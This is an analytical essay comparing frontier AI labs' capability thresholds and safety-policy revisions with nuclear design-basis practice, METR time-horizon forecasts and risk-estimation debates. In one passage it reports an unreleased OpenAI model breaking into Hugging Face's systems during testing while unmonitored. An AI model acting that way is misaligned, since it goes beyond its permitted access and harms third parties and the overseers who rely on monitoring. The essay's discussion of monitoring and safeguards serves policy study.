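Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyber attack, AI research and harmful manipulation. Neither of the other companies has a threshold for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind sets an alert level for its tests instead of a fixed buffer. The alert level is meant to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next round of testing.

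The companies' thresholds agree fairly well for weapons but much less for AI research. A developer whose progress had sped up threefold would be well past Anthropic's AI research threshold but well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold. Oddly, Anthropic also has no threshold for cyber attack, even though it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities.

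OpenAI's experience with its Critical cyber threshold shows that a model can reach a capability level before its developer has finished planning for it. In April 2025 the company had no Critical models and expected to update its framework before it had one. The framework did not specify safeguards for that level, and called for development to halt until OpenAI had specified them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold as worded in 2025. OpenAI had spent the intervening weeks strengthening and testing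 its protections, and judged them sufficient for release.

### What Anthropic changed, and why

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer first, in October 2024, saying that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer it needed. In its log of updates, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer and had relied on rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. The new policy asked for "informal estimates" of how further scaling would affect a model's results.

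The same update dropped the fixed tests. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Instead, the company had to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. This was stricter in one respect, because the company could no longer treat a model as safe when the evidence was unclear.

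Anthropic also lengthened the retest interval from three months to six, while keeping the fourfold trigger. It said frequent deadlines had led its teams to run tests when they should have been improving them. In its most recent round of tests, it had missed the deadline by three days, and it said the delay had produced better results. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Wanting more time for each test was reasonable, but the change also let a model develop for twice as long between scheduled tests.

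Anthropic has since removed the fourfold trigger from the policy, and the changelog does not include a separate reason for the removal. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research.

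In 2023 Anthropic described in detail the safeguards for two safety levels, ASL-2 and ASL-3, and left the higher levels for later. It promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it had models at the level below. It withdrew that promise in March 2025, reasoning that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. In February 2026 it stopped specifying lists of controls for future levels, having found such lists "overly rigid". It now describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about a model's risks, and which attackers the argument should cover.

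Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the February rewrite. It had reached what it called a "zone of ambiguity", in which tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had been slow to act on AI safety. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards for the higher levels, such as SL5, RAND's standard for security against the strongest state attackers. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. The rewrite also dropped the promise to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, described that promise as part of the original policy.

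As a result, a capability threshold no longer determines the safeguard. For models that could help create new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, which should stop the standard operations of leading intelligence agencies. For the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which was not meant to stop a state that specifically targeted the company.

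The threshold for automated AI research changed most often. Anthropic's 2023 policy instead had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In October 2024, Anthropic demoted this to a "checkpoint" because it no longer thought that these abilities, at the level it had chosen, required ASL-3. It then added the threshold for automated AI research and rewrote it four times in 21 months.

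| Version | What would count as crossing | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Significantly advancing AI development | Progress might outpace the company's ability to evaluate new risks |
| March 2025 | Two thresholds: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up effective scaling | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
| February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Part of the complete rewrite |
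| April 2026 | The same, with progress defined as the overall ability of AI | Readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | An observed or expected doubling that seems likely to lead to even faster progress | Steady or slowing progress should not count, even if AI is driving much of it |

The April clarification matters because researchers who produce twice as much do not necessarily advance the field twice as fast. They may still have to wait for computing time, for example.

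The July change is more debatable. Suppose effective compute is growing ninefold a year, as it did before, but would have slowed to threefold a year without AI systems doing research. Two years of growth at the slower rate equal one year at the faster rate, so AI has doubled the rate of progress. Under the July wording this does not count as a crossing, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that progress would probably stay steady if the slowdown from other causes continued to cancel out the help from AI. That is plausible, but the company would then depend heavily on AI systems to do research without having crossed the threshold meant to deal with them.

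Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and the independent evaluator METR has disagreed with the company about it. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. The newest wording had been in force for a week on that date.

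*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic had decided by November that the threshold was met, though it based this decision on the models it expected to build.

### The margin in months

A sixfold buffer sounds generous, but its value depends on how quickly a developer uses it up. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the number of months it takes to grow by a factor *k* is

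12 × ln *k* / ln *g*.

Anthropic's policy contains an illustrative figure for *g*. If computation grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

| | At 9 times a year | At 81 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold retest interval | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
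| Sixfold buffer | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Buffer left after a fourfold increase | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

In the worst case under the original numbers, a developer would therefore learn that a model was approaching the threshold about two months before the model reached it, or one month before at the faster pace. The three-month tests would usually have given more warning. At 9 times a year, a developer that tested every three months would have at least 6.8 months left when a test triggered, and one that tested every six months would have at least 3.8 months.

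At a growth rate of 81 times a year, however, the six months between tests is longer than the whole buffer. A model could pass one test and cross the threshold about five weeks before the next. A trigger based on effective compute avoids this problem because it prompts a test sooner when progress speeds up. Anthropic dropped that trigger and kept the fixed schedule, although its extra analyses for new models should catch some of the cases the schedule would miss.

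This acceleration has already begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the uncertainty was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times. If the earlier rate was ninefold a year, a sixfold buffer would shrink to between 3.3 and 7.5 months. These figures are only a rough guide, because METR measured scores on an index of ability rather than effective compute.

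OpenAI strengthened its protections for Astra in several weeks, partly because it was adding to safeguards it already had. Other defences, such as SL5 security, take years to prepare. A buffer of several weeks would be too short for that work, so a developer would have to start long before any test showed the defences were needed.

The calculation also assumes that ability rises smoothly with effective compute. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could give models new abilities with less additional training than before. If an ability appears suddenly, a model may use up the whole margin in one step.

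### Does capability track the danger?

Even a perfect measure of a model's ability would not measure the hazard, which also depends on what people can do with the model. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biological tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low. It also did not think the tests were enough to show that the risk was high. Making a weapon takes practical laboratory skill, which a written test can't measure.

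Hong and colleagues studied that skill directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks resembling the steps for reconstructing a virus, and randomly assigned them help from either mid-2025 AI models or the internet alone. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference well within chance.

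If high test scores had translated directly into danger from novices, the group with AI should have done much better. A developer that judged mid-2025 models by their scores alone would probably have overestimated how much they could help a beginner in a laboratory. But so few people finished in either group that the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate. Pooling the individual tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one. It also provides little evidence about experts, who might get more out of the same model.

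The result was already becoming outdated when it was published. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it rises about fourfold between mid-2025 and February 2026, the increase at which Anthropic's old policy called for retesting. Anthropic complained of the same problem with a laboratory trial it had supported, because more powerful models were available before the trial was complete. It also called the trial's results ambiguous.

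Tests of cyber attack resemble the real danger much more closely. When experts working with OpenAI tried Astra on a hardened browser, the model found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. A criminal would need to do nearly the same thing, although the victim might also have people watching for intruders. Astra also scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. The need for a replacement supports Anthropic's decision to stop relying on fixed tests, at least in fields where they stop being useful this quickly.

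In AI research, the clearest sign of danger is faster progress, which comes too late to be much use as a warning. OpenAI's framework calls it a "lagging indicator". Anthropic tried to address this by setting its threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress, whether observed or expected. This allows an earlier warning but makes the threshold depend on a forecast.

A developer can also underestimate a model. In 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) cites the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires new monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for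 every model at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring takes about 20% more computation.

This is still a capability threshold, but OpenAI set it at a level that an existing model had already reached. It is easier to tell whether a new model is at least as good as an old one than to tell whether it could cause a catastrophe. However, the company must pay for monitoring on many models that may not need it.

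### Revised or abandoned?

Anthropic can reasonably say that it revised its envelope as engineers are supposed to, and as TEPCO failed to do before the Fukushima accident. It published its changes and explained most of them. Its employee Holden Karnofsky pointed out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that it had always reserved the right to revise its commitments. Some of the changes added protection, such as the March 2025 version's new threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

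The method also worked at the first threshold that required new safeguards. Anthropic developed better filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests because its policy required them. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, although it had not established that its model had reached the threshold. A conservative design rule should work this way when measurements are poor.

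Anthropic could take precautions in that case because it knew how to build the safeguards at what it considered a reasonable cost. At the higher levels, the same rule would have required protections it could not build alone whenever it could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the existing threshold for automated research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it wanted. The old rule was therefore close to becoming very burdensome when the company rewrote it.

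Removing the buffer is also hard to reconcile with engineering practice. American reactor designers must add margin when their records are short, whereas Anthropic removed its numerical buffer when it found that it could not measure the margin. A figure that nobody can check offers limited protection, and the requirement for an affirmative case was a decent substitute for a time. But the company could have kept the fourfold trigger, which it could calculate from its own training records.

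The evidence is mixed. Anthropic applied its envelope successfully at ASL-3 but gave up on a binding one above that level. TEPCO's revised design tsunami was much too low, but outsiders could at least compare it with the height of the pumps. They can't make a similar comparison for Anthropic's higher thresholds, because the company no longer commits to a fixed set of safeguards that a model must have when it crosses them.

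## How far can the record of AI capabilities be extrapolated?

A developer that needs two years to build a safeguard has to estimate what models will be able to do in two years. Engineers estimating future tsunamis can use tide gauge records and a thousand years of sediment. The usable record for AI begins in 2019, and its tests keep becoming too easy for new models. Once most models score near 100% on a test, it can no longer show which are more capable.

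METR designed a measure to compare AI models across many years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes this remark and criticises using the measure for such extrapolation.

### The length of task a model can finish

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when a model succeeds at half of such tasks. Models usually work several times faster than people, so the horizon indicates how difficult a task the model can complete, not how long it spends working.

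METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. The model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. That figure is an average over tasks that vary a great deal. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but it always succeeded at a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

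The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. Over seven years of data, results on this scale rose from about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Fithian (2026) statistically reanalyzed the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 26 models and 228 tasks.

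A 50% success rate is a poor standard for safeguards. An employer wants a model that nearly always succeeds, but a criminal who can easily retry may be happy with one success in ten. On METR's curve, the horizon at any success rate *p* is *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*), where *h* is the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, which implies a *β* of about 0.6 and a 10% horizon of about 470 hours, or nearly twelve working weeks. But METR had no task longer than 30 hours, so the horizon most relevant to an attacker is far outside the range it tested.

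### Seven months or four

From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Growth has since sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. According to *AGI Progress Journal*, METR's figures in February 2026 were 183 days for the whole record and 123 days (about four months) for the period since 2023.

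If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) in *m* months.

| Time ahead | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | Fast forecast divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.6 |
| 1 year | 3.3-fold | 8-fold | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 11-fold | 64-fold | 5.9 |

Starting from 12 hours, the slower rate gives a horizon of about 130 hours after two years, or three working weeks. The faster rate gives 770 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. A developer could defend either rate. The slower rate is based on a longer record, but much of that record covers models built by methods that developers have since changed. The recent record covers current methods but is short. METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 ran from 100 to 149 days, so growth over two years could be from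 30-fold to 160-fold even if the trend did not change.

### Where the measure runs out

The starting point for extrapolation is also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The top of that range is about twelve times the bottom, and at the slower rate the horizon takes two years to grow that much.

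The range is so wide because METR had too few hard tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged its test suite in January, the suite had 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and METR had timed people on only five of them. By February, METR (2026) regarded the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May, a little over three months after the enlargement, it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

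With so few hard tasks, small decisions about the analysis make a large difference. When METR (2026) tested several in March, leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of them. Another trial counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed. This improved the model's results but lowered its estimated horizon to 9 hours, because removing the odd failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. METR still thought the choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of curve, often changing the result by a factor of two in either direction.

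Cotra's own forecast shows how difficult extrapolation is. In mid-January 2026 the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She forecast 24 hours because recent progress looked faster. Five weeks later METR published its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, and by March she expected more than 100 hours by December, if horizons that long could still be measured. She may well have been right to revise her forecast, but METR's estimate alone was weak evidence of a jump, because the bottom of its confidence interval was barely above the previous model's score.

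Cotra also doubted that the concept of a time horizon works for very long tasks. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several workers, but most year-long projects consist of many shorter pieces. If models could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a team of them, with some acting as managers, might be able to keep going on a project of almost any size. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work. If it did, a small further rise in the horizon would very greatly increase what models could do, an effect nuclear inspectors call a cliff edge.

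METR published a new version of its time horizon plot on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

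### Breaks in the record

Some other tests have changed too abruptly for anyone to fit a trend.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1%, March 2026 | 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 79% for Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | None | 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, November 2026 |

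ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made of interactive environments. People could solve all of them when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November scores in two posts about the new models. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The latest score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's table gives about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were both only a few months old, so the best score had roughly doubled in a few months.

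The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores comes from the test conditions. A developer that wrote "scores below 80% on ARC-AGI-3" into its design envelope would have to specify those conditions, because the same model could fall inside the envelope under some conditions and outside it under others.

A jump in a percentage score does not necessarily mean a jump in ability. If scores follow an S-shaped curve like METR's, a model that improves by equal steps could go from 1% to 10%, then to 55%, then to 93%. Forecasters can learn almost nothing from a score near zero about how many steps remain. In March 2026, nobody could have predicted from scores under 1% that models would pass most of the test by November. Single skills can change just as fast. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy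 game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

METR's acceleration estimate is a different kind of break because it concerns the trend in many tests combined. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data. They relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

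A factor of 1.9 is slightly larger than the speedup from a seven-month to a four-month doubling time. A developer that planned in October 2025 for one more year of progress at the old rate would have seen about two years' worth.

METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark progress had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, but the speed-up was only 1.4-fold when it included models from every developer. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) noted that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause. METR disclosed that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled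 the matter.

Forecasts also depend on whether the trend became steeper or took a single step up. After a single step, progress would continue at the old rate from a higher level, so a forecaster could keep the old doubling time. Mowshowitz thought that the public models alone were compatible with a single step at Claude Mythos Preview, but that the internal models METR had seen ruled this out. If so, outsiders working from public releases would have extrapolated the wrong trend.

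### The argument for extrapolating anyway

The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the doubling time to allow for errors in the human times. Individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. An error that doubles every horizon moves the whole trend line up without changing its slope. The check could not rule out another source of error, that METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

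METR found that an exponential curve fitted the time-horizon data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons there were very different in length.

People who expected a break have sometimes been wrong as well. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that larger-scale reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of little more than two hours. Progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps. Even Opus 4.6, which surprised Cotra, was close to the existing trend line according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

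A forecaster can also track the inputs to AI development. Data centres take a long time to build, so a developer knows roughly how much computation it will have next year. Revenue is another clue because it pays for computation. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Unlike a trend line through past scores, these inputs give a reason to expect progress to continue. But they don't show how much algorithms will improve, and if METR is right about the role of AI in Anthropic's research, that improvement now depends on the models themselves.

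### Doubts about what the trend means

A smooth trend may partly be a product of the scale used to measure it. Fithian found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, whereas longer tasks became steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objected more broadly that no measure of AI ability has equal intervals like those on a thermometer. Without equal intervals, it is hard to say whether progress is exponential. A developer can partly avoid this objection by forecasting performance on a particular task that matters, such as breaking into a hardened server, instead of forecasting "capability".

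Changes in training are another reason to doubt that the record can be extrapolated. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, so the recent speed-up in AI progress may not extend to other work. It could also fade as scaling up reinforcement learning becomes more expensive. Average scores hide this unevenness. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that the model had the highest overall score on Epoch AI's index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

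The gap is widest between benchmarks and real work. Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded them by the standard it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tied on Epoch AI's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and struggled to identify the important findings.

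Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. He estimated that, at an 80% success rate, benchmarks implied time horizons 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because he had to convert index scores into time horizons, but only an enormous conversion error could explain a gap of that size.

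These findings are good evidence that the time horizon overstates how much ordinary work AI can take over. They give less reason to discount it for cyberattacks, where tests closely resemble the real task, so a developer should probably plan on the faster trend there. For biological weapons, benchmark scores have poorly predicted what novices can do in a laboratory, and neither doubling time helps much in predicting how quickly that danger will grow.

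New tests can restore some room to measure improvement. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test in November that covers cybersecurity, biology and nine other fields, and the best model scored only 12%. But a new test has no past scores to extrapolate from, and ARC-AGI-3 had even more room for improvement in March.

A forecast for the next six months is therefore much safer than one for the next two years. Over six months, assuming a four-month doubling time instead of a seven-month one changes the forecast by a factor of 1.6, which is smaller than the error in measuring today's models. A developer could cover both rates with a generous capability margin. Over two years, the forecasts differ by a factor of six, before allowing for any further acceleration. The SL5 standard's drafters expect companies to need about two years to reach the strongest security, so a developer would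 have to start without knowing whether, by the time it finishes, its models will be able to do tasks that take a programmer three weeks or four months.

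## Does AI lack the stable hazard that a design basis assumes?

Forecasts of AI capabilities can be badly wrong, as the tsunami forecast at Fukushima was. But the tsunami hazard had hardly changed in a thousand years, so anyone who took the older evidence seriously could have corrected the estimate. People who doubt that AI presents such a stable hazard tend to treat four claims as one: AI catastrophes have no past frequency, nobody can list the possible outcomes, the hazard responds to the safeguards, and the safeguards get stronger or weaker with each new model. All four are at least partly true, but some are much stronger objections to a design basis than others.

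### No past frequency

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that governments should not rely on any estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Most of their argument also applies to less severe AI disasters that have never happened.

One way to justify a probability is to count similar cases. A car insurer can look at past accidents among drivers in the same city, and its estimate might shift by 20% depending on which drivers it counts. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor thought none of these is evidence about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

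A good theory can make up for missing cases, as it does for asteroids. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones. They know how the frequency of impacts falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to the large ones. AI has had small incidents too, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but nobody has found a law that connects their number to the chance of a catastrophe.

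Without cases or a theory, forecasters fall back on judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people trained in forecasting, spent months trying to persuade each other. Few changed their minds. These were their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Forecasters | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
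|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Mistakes about rare events barely affect a forecaster's track record, so a better record is little reason to trust someone's forecasts of such events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast. One always reports that probability, while the other never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If they answered different questions, each would need to make on the order of 100 million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better under a standard scoring rule.

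That number assumes the forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out. With true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, they then need roughly 11/*ε*² questions, where *ε* is the lowest probability the cautious forecaster will report. That is about 100,000 questions for a floor of 1% and about a billion for a floor of 1 in 10,000, the British cut-off for natural hazards, so the conclusion still holds.

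The direct record is also far too short. There has been no AI-assisted pandemic in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the exceedance formula, four years without one are compatible with an annual probability as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. Hardly anyone thinks the probability is that high, but their reasons don't come from this record.

A developer therefore can't design for the one-in-10,000-year AI catastrophe. But many design bases, such as the severed pipe and the NRC's attackers, don't use a frequency.

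The US Treasury does something similar for terrorism insurance. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of the scenarios that the Treasury sends to insurers. On a Tuesday morning in Atlanta, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT scatters 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and a light wind carries it about 10 kilometres to the north-east. The Treasury specifies the street corner. Insurers have to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' compensation. No one has ever carried out such an attack, but an insurer can still find out whether it could pay the claims, because it doesn't have to estimate how likely the attack is.

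Carpenter and colleagues wrote a comparable story for AI, in which a terrorist uses a model to help make a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 subway passengers. They then looked for points where someone could interrupt the plot. For example, a developer could monitor its model for relevant requests, and security agencies could check laboratories for missing materials. Used this way, the story already serves much of the purpose of a design basis event.

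One weakness of this reply is that choosing a worst credible case still takes some idea of what is likely. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer gave an example from the oil industry, where a reactor explosion is credible and a meteor strike is not. Engineers can dismiss the meteor because they know roughly how rare such strikes are. For AI, an argument about what is credible soon becomes the argument about probabilities that the method was supposed to avoid.

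A design basis event also has to be something the system can survive. The engineer, who was expressing personal views and not those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took human extinction as the worst credible outcome and mostly doubted that anyone could limit the damage from a hostile superintelligence. British operators can exclude an event the system can't survive, such as the burst pressure vessel, only by making a demanding argument that it won't happen. Nobody can yet make such an argument about superintelligence, and the engineer advised against building it. The engineer pointed out that mature industries don't begin operations whose safety they can't guarantee to the required level.

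Narayanan and Kapoor drew the opposite lesson. They opposed restrictions on AI development, which they thought would probably increase the danger. But that is also a prediction about an unprecedented event, and it rests on no more past cases than the forecasts they criticised. It is easier to accept their other recommendation, which was to adopt policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Protecting model weights from theft probably qualifies, and a developer can decide what kind of thief to defend against without estimating the chance of extinction.

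### Outcomes that nobody can list

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people know the possible events but not their probabilities, as when a bettor knows which horses are running but not their odds. The political scientist Carpenter and three co-authors at Harvard believe the uncertainty about frontier AI is worse, because many of its possible harms have never happened and nobody has thought of them. The probabilities of all possible outcomes must sum to one, so an analyst with an incomplete list can't be sure that any of the probabilities are right.

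They compared AI with medicine. A new drug may damage the liver in a way that no chemist foresaw, but doctors know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and roughly how much harm it does. Medicine took more than a century to develop the diagnoses and reporting systems needed to count side effects. AI has no comparable diagnoses or reporting systems for its largest harms.

An industry's history can also mislead people about what belongs on the list. Carpenter and colleagues borrowed the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. TEPCO's original design tsunami, copied from a single wave in 1960, is an example. With AI, the worst possible event may get worse over time, so even a complete record of past events would not be enough to determine what safeguards must withstand.

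One proposed remedy is to produce disaster scenarios on a regular schedule. A team writes a detailed story, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost. An agency combines the estimates, publishes them and commissions another story. Splitting the work matters because people who have just invented a vivid catastrophe are likely to overestimate its probability.

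The mathematics is simple at its core. If a type of event happens *λ* times a year on average and costs *ξ* each time, the expected annual loss is *λξ*. An analyst who doesn't study hypothetical events may still notice this one, with probability *π*. On average, that analyst underestimates the annual loss by

(1 − *π*)*λξ*.

Suppose an event happens once in 50 years on average and costs $10 billion, for an expected loss of $200 million a year. If an analyst has a one-in-four chance of thinking of it, their estimate will be too low by an average of $150 million a year.

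The formula leaves out events that neither group has imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledged that a long list might make the people who wrote it overconfident about what it omits. The underwriters also estimate frequencies by judgement, so their estimates are open to the same objection as the extinction forecasts. The scenarios are probably more useful than the prices attached to them.

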